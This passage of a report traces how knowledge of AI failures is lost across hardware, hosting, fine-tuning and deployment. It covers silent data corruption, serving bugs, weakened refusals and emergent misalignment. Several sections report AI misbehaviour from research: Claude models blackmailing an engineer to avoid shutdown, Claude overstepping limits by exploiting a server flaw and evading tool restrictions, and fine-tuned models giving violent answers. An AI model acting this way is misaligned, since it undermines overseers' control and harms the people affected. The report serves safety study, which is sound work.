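The error then enters a training update. In each step, the chips run the model on some text to measure how well it predicts the next piece (the forward pass), then work back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass). These calculated changes are called the gradient. Groups of chips run copies of the model on different batches of text, average their gradients and apply the same update, so a mistake on one chip can reach every copy.

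The error may fade as later, correct updates outweigh it. It may also persist if the parameters move away from the values they would otherwise have had. Or the numbers may grow until they are invalid, which can stop the run.

The developer sees only a jump in the loss or a crash, and engineers usually blame software for both. In one case Zheng and colleagues describe, ByteDance's engineers ran the same training ten times from one saved point. The loss jumped in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and then jumped again at different steps. A software bug would normally have made it jump at the same step each time. In another case, a chip miscounted some data and the program crashed several lines later, in code that was correct. Engineers often spent days or weeks looking for a bug before suspecting the hardware.

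### How often it happens, and to whom

In 2023 Google's Gemini team estimated that silent data corruption affected its training every week or two. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites this estimate and Meta's report of six interruptions from the same cause in 54 days of training Llama 3.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from a detector that ByteDance ran during its own training jobs. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the detector found 18 incidents on 13 faulty chips. Only three of the incidents had shown up as training failures, so engineers would probably have missed most of them without the detector.

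These figures imply one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. A job on 10,000 chips would have one about every eight days, which is close to Google's old estimate. A small firm that fine-tunes models continuously on 64 chips would wait about three and a half years. By then, at the worked example's rate of forgetting, it would retain about 1% of what it learned from the previous incident.

ByteDance's rate may not hold for other chips, and incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second as engineers removed the bad chips. But even if the true rate is several times higher, only firms with very large clusters can get regular practice with these faults.

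### What each firm can see

A chip maker knows its design fully and can trace a fault to a particular circuit, but it usually lacks the customer's software and data, which often determine whether the fault appears. In a study by Lei and colleagues, the manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which run for hours, identified two of eight machines with known faults. These were hard cases, because all eight had passed stress tests before they went into service. But Zheng and colleagues found that standard tests also missed over 60% of ByteDance's defective chips.

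A cloud operator watches thousands of machines over years and can compare them with one another. Ma and colleagues describe a cloud platform that tests each new machine, partly with a short training run whose correct result it already knows, and tests it again when a customer gives it back. The platform cannot run these tests while a customer is using the machine, which can be for months if the training run is large. Some of the faulty machines in the study had passed their first checks and failed only after somebody had trained models on them.

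The model developer has the loss curve, the crash reports and the data that triggered the fault, but cannot easily tell which chip is responsible. Zheng and colleagues found that the error counters, clock speeds and temperatures of defective chips looked normal. The developer also cannot add fault checks everywhere. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that much of the arithmetic runs in the chip vendors' closed software libraries, which outside checks cannot modify.

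Engineers from all three firms could meet and still not know which chip was faulty, because nobody knows until someone repeats the suspect training step on that chip and on a healthy one. So this isn't quite fragmentation as the people-in-one-room test defines it.

ByteDance could do this because it had the machines, the training software and the data. Its system divides the cluster into two halves and gives both the same text. The results should match to the last bit, so engineers can trace a mismatch to a group of machines and then to a single chip. They first had to make every calculation run in a fixed order, since computers round numbers and the order of the terms can slightly change a sum. They also had to avoid recording intermediate results in too much detail. When they did so, two of the defective chips made fewer errors, perhaps because the recording changed the timing of the work.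 By mid-2026 the system had found 40 defective chips and cut diagnosis time from days to under an hour.

Separate firms could divide this work, but either the developer would have to hand over part of its model and data, or the cloud operator would have to let the developer test suspect machines and report back. A developer that rents a whole cluster could run ByteDance's comparison itself if its engineers could build it. Even ByteDance depended on the manufacturer to explain why its chips had aged. Manufacturers don't fully understand these faults either. A summary of Nvidia's talk *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training* calls the effect of silent errors on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood".

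### Real faults and simulated ones

Few researchers can get hold of a defective chip. Ma and colleagues, who work at Harvard and Amazon, borrowed 15 faulty machines that were due to be repaired and put back into service. Most others have to make healthy hardware behave as if it were faulty. Three teams did so in 2026:

- Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, included Nvidia engineers, so they could simulate defects in the actual design of the company's H100 chip.
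- Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, altered the numbers going into a healthy GPU's matrix multiplications.
- Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, from Zhejiang University and Huawei, flipped bits in the model's intermediate results.

| Study | Source of the faults | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 15 faulty machines | A 32-layer model from scratch, and Mistral 7B (fine-tuning) |
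| Zheng and colleagues | 23 faulty GPUs | ByteDance's own |
| Lei and colleagues | 13 faulty GPUs | ByteDance's own |
| Tyagi and colleagues | Simulation, from the chip's design | GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million parameters, in 7,664 runs |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Simulation, in the chip's instructions | Llama-type models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters |
| Xia and colleagues | Simulation, in the training software | Four models with 124 million to about 1 billion parameters |

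Ma and colleagues paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. The errors never disturbed the gradient by more than about 5%, and during pretraining the loss was almost the same on every machine, but the models' parameters still drifted apart. When they fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer multiple-choice questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the answers differed no more than they would have if the training data had come in another order. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading-comprehension task, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right. The same faulty machine produced normal models on other tasks.

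In simulations by Tyagi and colleagues, 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the number format, ended with a model that predicted text as well as normal. Others crashed or finished with a worse model. With the mildest kind of damage, the loss looked normal throughout, but the models did worse on tests of language understanding.

The number format also affected whether anyone would notice a fault. Crashes are expensive, but engineers can learn from them. With a compact 8-bit format, 42% of the smaller model's runs crashed and only 0.5% finished with a degraded model. With the 16-bit format FP16, 17% crashed and 11% finished degraded.

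Altenbernd and colleagues estimated that each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. They watched for unusually large updates and repeated the suspect step, which restored normal results and slowed training by about 1%. Xia and colleagues found that errors in the calculations that decide which earlier words the model attends to hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Their protection method, which repeats those calculations and monitors others, increased one model's running time by 1.65% and another's by 6.76%.

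Both remedies assume that when the chip repeats a calculation, it will get it right or at least make a different error. Altenbernd and colleagues switched off their simulated faults during the repeat. All the incidents that Lei and colleagues studied came from permanent defects. Most of these defects caused errors only intermittently, so repeating the step would often have exposed them, but a chip that makes the same error every time would pass the check.

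The simulations also gave different results about where errors do most harm. Altenbernd and colleagues saw lasting damage almost only from errors in the backward pass, while the other two teams also saw it from errors in the forward pass. The three teams simulated different faults, and it is hard to say whose were the most realistic. Altenbernd and colleagues mostly flipped one bit at a time, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated a GPU down to its logic gates, found that single-bit flips were a minority of such errors. Until someone checks these results on faulty hardware, developers have no reliable list of calculations to protect. Cloud operators and the largest developers are best placed to do this because they have the faulty chips.

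### Three bugs at Anthropic

Faults in the computing can also affect a model after training, while it is answering users. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse or less consistent. At first this looked like normal variation. The company later traced it to three separate bugs, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* describes:

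- A routing error connected with the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output. It affected two Opus models for four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.
- A hidden bug in XLA, a compiler that Google developed, affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip, and this one mistranslated a step that quickly picks out the likeliest next words.

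Anthropic ran Claude on three families of chips and wanted users to get equally good answers from all of them. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms and affected a different share of requests. The company said this produced a "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". It promised more sensitive tests, run in more places, which suggests that its existing tests were not sensitive enough either. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without invading users' privacy. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether the choice of chips was worth the trouble it caused.

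Only the compiler bug was in another company's product. It is a fair example of divided knowledge because Google's engineers knew the compiler, while Anthropic received the complaints about Claude. Anthropic was responsible for the other two bugs, which were also hard to find.

A similar episode in 2026 involved only Anthropic. Users of its programming tool, Claude Code, complained for six weeks about the tool's quality, although the models themselves were not at fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the problem to three unrelated changes to the product, each of which affected a different portion of users at a different time. One change was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour's break. A bug caused it to do so at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful,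 according to Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026).

Several faults at once can confuse even a firm that controls everything involved. A boundary between firms probably adds to the confusion, but these two episodes are too different to show by how much.

### The same model at different hosts

The developer of an open-weight model has even less control, because any hosting company can run the model on its own machines. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied 29 hosts in the last quarter of 2025 and found that 23 offered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were usually close to the developer's, but the hosts differed in speed, in the length of text they accepted and in how they reported errors. Some sent the wrong error code or an empty message. For another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing the best host for each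 request was about 90% faster than going directly to the developer. Li and colleagues work for a company that compares hosts and routes requests among them, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of host matters.

They measured the service, not the quality of the answers. Hosts can also affect the answers, such as by storing the parameters with fewer digits to save memory or by adding their own safety filters. The hospital software's missing drug doses could also result from a length limit, if the developer moved to a host that silently cuts off the end of a long consultation.

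A customer can check some of this from outside. Li and colleagues mention a statistical test that compares a host's answers with those of a reference copy of the model, to see whether both sets could plausibly come from the same model. They also found that customers kept using older models after newer ones came out. One likely reason is that customers had already tested the older models in their own products and would have to repeat that testing for a new one.

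### Faults before and after safety testing

All this evidence concerns quality or reliability. The training studies measured loss, accuracy and lost time, Anthropic's users complained of poor answers, and Li and colleagues measured speed, price and compatibility. None of it shows, for example, whether a fault made a model more willing to help with something dangerous. Ma and colleagues could have tested this with their paired machines by fine-tuning the same model on a faulty and a healthy machine, then comparing how often each version refused harmful requests.

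For safety, the timing of a fault may matter more than its size. Faults in training occur before the developer tests the finished model, so their effects are already present during testing, though the tests may miss some of them. Faults in serving come after those tests. The bugs in Anthropic's TPU servers and in the compiler changed the answers of models that were already on sale, and a host that stores the parameters less precisely can do the same. Some users then get a model that behaves differently from the one the developer tested. Catching this requires repeating a few safety tests through the live service, on every type of chip and at every host. A developer can do that on its own servers, but for an open-weight model the hosts or their customers have to do it, and they may not know which tests the developer ran.

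## Training and fine-tuning: what is lost when another firm adapts the model

Fine-tuning changes a model deliberately, unlike the accidental changes a host may make. The firm doing it usually has the parameters, or paid access to them, and whatever the developer has published. Nobody can tell from the parameters which training runs the developer abandoned, which data caused trouble or which safety tests its engineers no longer trust, even though every training decision helped to shape them.

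### What Anthropic learned from repairing Claude

Much of this experience stays with the developer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It describes how Anthropic repaired a serious fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown when researchers put them in fictional dilemmas.

The team considered that the safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, that another part of the training might have encouraged it, or that the safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training used chats in which the model only talked to a user, whereas in the dilemmas it worked as an agent, with tools that let it act by itself. There it probably relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly.

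Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases like the test, in all of which the AI behaved well, helped surprisingly little. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well helped much more. So did training on conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice, although these look nothing like the test. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

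| Data added to the training | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour and reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Most of the advice's benefit came from a late step in preparing it, when Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. An outsider with only the finished model could hardly have worked this out.

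Another drawback of training on cases like the test was that it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect. Anthropic had used such cases to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the test. A company that compared the two models on this test would have thought them equally safe. Anthropic's engineers had reason to trust Sonnet 4.5's score less, and the company explained why in May 2026, by which time it had newer models.

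Alignment training (training a model to behave as its developer intends) often generalises poorly, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models. Lindsey wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A firm that takes over a model therefore needs to know in which contexts the developer's safety training held up, which an overall safety score does not show.

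Even a published method may not work elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs, which reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a similar idea with documents from another group. In realistic tests, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so the second result does not refute the first. But Kutasov and colleagues had warned that other laboratories might find that undocumented details mattered. If so, some of the know-how was tacit even though the team was trying to share it.

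Developers also have good reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour that staff had seen during testing and everyday work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of one of its tools. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations and left out details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A firm building an agent on Claude can use the list to know what to watch for, but it would need the details to reproduce the failures in its own product.

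### Labellers and what they notice

Some of the first people to see a model fail work for companies other than its developer. Developers hire labelling firms to supply people who write sample answers, compare pairs of answers or try to provoke bad ones. A worker who has rated several hundred answers about medicines may notice that the model sounds most confident when it has the dose wrong. If the form only lets the worker mark which of two answers is better, the developer receives those preferences but doesn't learn what the worker noticed unless somebody asks.

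A labelling firm that works for several laboratories, like a fine-tuning supplier with several clients, might recognise a fault that each client would treat as a glitch. Confidentiality clauses may prevent the firm from telling them, and its workers may move to another project before anyone asks. This is an inference from how the work is organised, as there is little public evidence of what these firms pass on.

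Kutasov and colleagues provide one sign that preferences can be a poor substitute for judgement. Developers commonly train a preference model on people's ratings so that software can score far more answers than people could. When the Anthropic team used its preference model to choose the best examples of good behaviour in the dilemmas, the resulting training worked even worse than the version that reached 15%. The team thinks the preference model was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in that setting. Claude wrote and revised the advice that worked so well. If AI takes over more of this work, human labellers will see fewer failures, and the developer will have to decide whether any person reads the drafts.

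### Harmless data and weaker refusals

A model that has passed its developer's tests can lose some of its safety behaviour when another firm trains it further. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that this can happen even with harmless data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models from several families that refused almost all harmful requests, fine-tuned them on ordinary questions and answers, and measured how many harmful requests the models then answered.

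After 100 harmless examples, the share was as high as 85.7%. In one Llama 3.1 model, it rose from 0% to 67% after 100 examples and was 68% after 5,000, so nearly all the damage came at the start. A firm that checked only whether the model was still useful might not have noticed, because in a parallel experiment 100 examples reduced accuracy on science questions by only about 10%.

Choosing the data carefully did not help much. The team compared random examples with those that conflicted most with the safety training and those that conflicted least, and all three sets did similar damage.

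The researchers then looked inside the models to see what had changed. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the last ones largely determine what it writes. When the fine-tuned model read a harmful request, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for answering grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the state of the final layer from one version of the model into the other had the largest effect on whether it leaned towards refusing. Safety training seems to have taught the models to connect a recognised danger with a refusal, and fine-tuning had disturbed that connection while leaving the recognition largely intact.

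This explains why the repair is easy. A few safety examples brought the refusals back, and making the model start its answer in the style of a refusal could halve the share of harmful requests it went on to answer. Prevention was less reliable. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, reduced the early damage but protected less as the amount of data grew.

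The adapting firm can deal with this failure mode without expert judgment if it knows to test refusals again after every round of fine-tuning, which a developer could tell it in one sentence. Guo and colleagues did the safety training themselves, and a large developer's may withstand fine-tuning better, but a firm can find out only by testing.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also cause a problem that refusal tests would miss. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from weakened refusals because the model misbehaves even when no one asks for anything harmful.

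The early figures depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they gave interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 5,400 examples of insecure code and 240 new prompts. They also trained a second copy of each model on secure code, to separate the effect of the security holes from that of fine-tuning in general.

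One prompt began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The completion from DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code was about ending the friendship, while the one from the copy trained on insecure code included "track them down and confront them with a gun".

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) did so in both training runs. Three more did so in one of the two. Other kinds of data can also cause misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of a model's answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data, although the prompts came from outside those fields. Researchers choose data for such experiments to provoke the effect, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary fine-tuning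 goes wrong.

#### Stopping in time

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models learned the task first and became misaligned later. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and still behaved normally. Across all seven affected runs, stopping at the last safe point preserved an average of 93% of task performance, though two runs lost 13% and 25%. On this evidence, they call emergent misalignment an avoidable result of training for too long.

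To avoid this misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every five steps, tested every saved version for it and compared the results with those of the copy trained on secure code. A firm unaware of the problem would have no reason to do this. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give Schreiber and Goldstein the intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they could not use the method there. They trained that model more gently instead, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the performance on the task. A customer in the same position depends on the developer for tools as well as advice.

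A firm's access to a model also affects how well it can diagnose misbehaviour. Lindsey describes a growing need to trace misbehaviour to its root cause, which often means finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. An outside firm with the skill can study the internal workings of an open-weight model. With a rented model it sees only the text, and Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

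Some repairs also do less than they seem to. When training was stopped early, DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour about as well as the copy trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B did as badly as its fully trained version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which three other repairs made the misbehaviour rarer, but it still reappeared in certain contexts, some of them harmless.

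Researchers also disagree about how much the training schedule matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several schedules on one narrow task and found no run in which the model learned the task as well and stayed better aligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists three rival explanations for the misalignment: fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character already latent in the model, the model infers a bad intention from the data, or something in the training process itself is responsible. The developer's and adapter's engineers could not settle this by meeting, because some of the missing know-how does not exist yet.

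#### What the original model contributes

The developer's choices seem to affect how a model reacts to later training by another firm. Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of the original models as they read the test questions, and from this alone could predict how well aligned the answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning. But nobody has yet found a way to make a model immune to misalignment from such training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites a study of four versions of a model with different pretraining data, all of which became misaligned, including the version that had behaved best before.

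Hopkins and colleagues found a similar dependence in their experiments on fairness. When an upstream model met certain fairness standards, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy changed for the models built on it, even if the downstream firm defined fairness differently. A firm that cannot reverse such an upstream choice may have to change supplier.

The adapter's own data may also come from several suppliers. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, provide evidence that data from two sources can interact in ways that neither shows alone. Each supplier could therefore test its own data properly and still miss a problem in the combined data.

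### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor adapted a model on a much larger scale than a small firm that fine-tunes one on a few hundred examples. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company turned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has just over a trillion parameters, into a model for programming. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large amount of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many programming tasks and receives rewards for good solutions.

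Cursor had considered two other Chinese models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It compared them on their coding knowledge, how well they kept track of many edits to a file, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they would run. It does not list safety among its criteria.

The engineers learned much about how such a model fails in training that a customer renting a finished model would not have learned. At one stage the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in its code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor added rewards to correct such habits. It also found that a fast, approximate form of division made training collapse after about a hundred steps with one number format but did no harm with another.

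Firms can evidently work together well on a problem they can define precisely, as Cursor did when it worked closely with a third firm, Fireworks AI. Fireworks AI ran Kimi K2.5 during reinforcement learning while Cursor updated it. The model uses only some of its parts, known as experts, for each token, and small numerical differences could lead the two firms' systems to choose different experts for the same text. To prevent this, Fireworks AI's system reported which experts it had chosen, and Cursor's training software repeated most of those choices.

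The report contains far less about safety. Cursor describes tests of whether the model follows instructions, understands vague requests, copes with interruptions and avoids editing code when the user has only asked a question. The last of these protects users, since an unwanted edit can break a program. But none of the tests it describes checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests or behaves well outside programming. According to a note to the results, OpenAI's safety filters refused eight tasks across two of its models, and Cursor scored them as failures. That is reasonable in a test of coding ability, but a firm that relied on such scores would have little reason to preserve refusals.

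In a public statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi provided the foundation for Composer 2 and explained that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks under a commercial agreement. The statement did not mention safety. Cursor had not named Kimi in its launch announcement, an omission that co-founder Aman Sanger later called "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Until Kimi's role became public, a customer who knew of a weakness in Kimi would not have known to look for it in Composer. A duty to document a model's origins would at least prevent that problem.

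These publications do not show whether Cursor compared refusals before and after its training, whether Moonshot gave Cursor any unpublished notes on Kimi's development, or whether Cursor reported its findings to Moonshot. The results from Guo and colleagues give some reason to ask, because Cursor changed all of the model's parameters using far more than 100 examples. Emergent misalignment is less of a worry because Cursor rewarded good code, not code with security holes, although Kimi is in the size range where emergent misalignment appeared most consistently.

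The developer of the next version, Composer 2.5, is harder to identify. The model started from the same version of Kimi, but *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the total computing. If so, Cursor probably knows more than Moonshot about how Composer behaves and why. Moonshot still knows more about the pretraining data, and so about faults that began there.

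### Whether the adapter knows better

Firms that adapt models can reasonably reply that they know their own use better than the developer does. Cursor's experience supports this. Its engineers found that scores on public tests often had little to do with how useful a model was to programmers, so they built a test from their own coding sessions. The typical task had a 390-character description, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 characters in two public tests, and required changes to 181 lines of code instead of 7 to 10. Kimi K2.5 solved 36.0% of these tasks and Composer 2 solved 61.3%.

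Anthropic's experience also supports the reply. Its safety training consisted mostly of chats when the model could already work as an agent. A customer that used Claude only as an agent might have noticed the mismatch earlier, at least if it had looked for misbehaviour as well as errors.

However, the adapter knows most about how the model behaves in its intended use, and some of the failures in these experiments appeared outside that use. A firm that fine-tunes a model on code has no obvious reason to ask it about betrayal, but its users may, and an agent that writes code will encounter passwords, private messages and other situations that coding tests don't cover. The developer is more likely to have tested the model widely, but before the adapter changed it. The adapter could run the developer's broad tests on the adapted model if the developer shares them.

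The adapting firm may also be able to repair a model without knowing its history. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor and tried again. Their best methods also worked in separate tests and on larger models, and did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point made no difference.

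If this becomes routine, a small firm could buy much of the skill it lacks. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests already measure. Someone has to tell the agents what to look for, and a developer learns this from its failed runs and internal incidents.

### Copying a model by its answers

Distillation separates a firm even further from the developer. The firm collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to give similar ones. The firm needs neither the teacher's parameters nor any contact with its developer. The student may behave much like the teacher, but the firm learns nothing about which earlier versions of the teacher failed or how the developer corrected them.

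Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) showing that misalignment can pass from a teacher model to a student model, and conclude that preventing the problem in the teacher is better than correcting it downstream. The firm training the student may not know about the teacher's fault, and the teacher's developer may not know that the student exists.

A student model can also learn good behaviour from another model's answers, but only if the firm asks the right questions. A firm that wants its model to program better will collect answers about programming, which will contain almost no refusals. These would resemble the harmless data that weakened refusals in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, and could weaken any safety training the student already had. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results from answers that Claude had written, which suggests that a student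 could learn a good deal from such answers. But Anthropic's researchers needed many attempts to discover that they should ask for advice about other people's dilemmas.

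## Deployment: who sees failures in use, and whether reports travel back

Many of a model's failures will happen in front of people who didn't train or adapt it, however carefully that work was done. People can learn from such a failure only if a report reaches someone who can find the cause.

### One missing dose

Suppose a doctor talks to a patient for 50 minutes, and the hospital's software writes a summary that leaves out the dose of a blood thinner. The doctor can notice this only by remembering the dose or checking the recording. Typing in the missing dose is then quicker than reporting the omission, which mostly helps other people. The patient has the most at stake but may never read the summary.

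If the doctor does report it, the hospital may pass the report to the company that made the software. That company can recognise some causes, since it wrote the model's instructions and chose the fine-tuning data. It has good reason to fix the fault, because it wants to keep the hospital as a customer, but less reason to tell anyone else. A useful report to the laboratory would include a confidential medical conversation as an example, and a warning to other hospitals would publicise a defect in the company's own product.

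The host can see that a long request arrived and an answer went back. If its system cut off the end of the consultation, its records may contain the explanation, but the request will probably look like a success. The host has no reason to investigate unless a customer complains.

The laboratory that trained the model could recognise a cause in the model and warn every other customer, but it is furthest from the doctor. If doctors report one omission in five, hospitals forward half of those reports and software companies pass on a tenth of what they receive, the laboratory hears about 1% of the omissions. These figures are invented, but each extra handover can only lower the number of reports that reach the laboratory. At that rate, a laboratory whose model serves 500 hospitals, each with 20 omissions a month, would still receive 100 reports a month, enough to show a pattern if somebody collected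 them in one place.

Even when a failure report arrives, it may not lead to the cause. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that different inputs to an AI system can produce the same output, so engineers often cannot trace a bad answer to a single source. A carmaker can look up which supplier made a faulty airbag, but when an AI system leaves a dose out of its answer, there is no part number to look up.

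### Who may read the conversations

The conversation is the best evidence of such a failure. Under the terms that providers published in 2025, who held it depended on how the software company obtained the model. When business customers used OpenAI's models directly, OpenAI by default kept their requests and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse, though it could agree to keep nothing. Microsoft sold the same models through its Azure cloud and told customers that OpenAI could not see their requests or answers. Microsoft itself could store some of them to check for abuse, and its staff could review any that looked suspicious. Amazon likewise said that the developers of the models on its Bedrock service could not access customers' conversations.

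| How the software company gets the model | Who may hold the conversations | What the model's developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| From the developer's own service | The software company and, for a limited time, the developer | Stored conversations, within the limits of the contract |
| Through a cloud platform | The software company and, on some platforms, the cloud company | Only what a customer or the cloud company passes on |
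| By downloading an open-weight model | The software company and any host it uses | Nothing, and it may not know that the product exists |

These limits exist for good reasons. Hospitals have to keep patients' information confidential, and businesses include unpublished code and contracts in their requests. Some customers choose a cloud platform or a downloaded model because the developer cannot read what they send. A developer that insisted on reading everything would lose these customers, and their patients and employees would have somewhat less privacy.

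A developer with access to a conversation may still miss a failure in it, because abuse checks look for customers who misuse the model. A doctor whose summary lacks a dose has not misused anything, so the developer could hold the conversation for the full 30 days and delete it without anyone noticing the fault.

A firm can keep in touch with its customers without reading their conversations. One company offered its machine learning software both as open source and as a download that required an email address. An employee preferred the second option because the company then knew who its users were and could write to them. The developer of an open-weight model could also collect email addresses and use them to send warnings, but it would not have addresses for people who got their copies from someone else.

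### Somebody else's job

That employee was one of 27 people whom Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed about responsibility for harm in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The interviewees included engineers, researchers and managers from start-ups, multinationals, universities and open-source projects. Most of them readily agreed that AI could do harm, but they almost always thought that dealing with it was a job for another team or firm.

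An engineer in the middle of the chain placed responsibility both upstream and downstream. The engineer had built translation demonstrations from existing open-source parts and did not take full responsibility for the framework underneath them. The engineer also did not expect to deal with biased translations, reasoning that whoever used the work next would know about bias and that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Someone further upstream compared the work to making a machine that makes pipes, which a customer might then turn into gun barrels.

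Firms closer to users also kept their engineers at a distance from them. At a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients, programme managers stood between the engineers and the users. The technical lead was sometimes drawn into conversations with customers, and welcomed the process change the company was making to prevent this. But such conversations are one of the few ways an engineer can find out what goes wrong in use.

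Growth also weakens these contacts. One interviewee knew every current client personally but expected to lose track of them once there were 10,000. Another had worked closely with a customer to build a system at the customer's site, but did not know what the customer had done with it after the prototype, because the interviewee's company could not follow up on every project.

Developers sometimes noticed a problem because they had looked at the raw data. A client asked one team for "object tracking", and an engineer who watched the client's videos saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would record their breaks as idleness. Widder and Nafus think she may have been the only person on the team to inspect the data. The team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew.

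The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release and focused more on bias, surveillance and military use than on malfunctions. Engineers may well feel more responsible for a missing dose than for a customer's choice of target. Widder and Nafus also found people who did look downstream, often because they feared for their own or their company's reputation. Still, the translation engineer's assumption that the next firm will catch the problem could be just as harmful in a hospital, particularly if the next firm assumes the laboratory has already dealt with it.

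### Tests of a bare model and tests of a whole system

Safety tests can leave a similar gap. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that most tests examine either the model alone or the finished application from the outside. Testing the model alone misses the instructions, filters, databases and tools that other firms add later. Testing the application can reveal a bad result, but not which part or combination of parts produced it.

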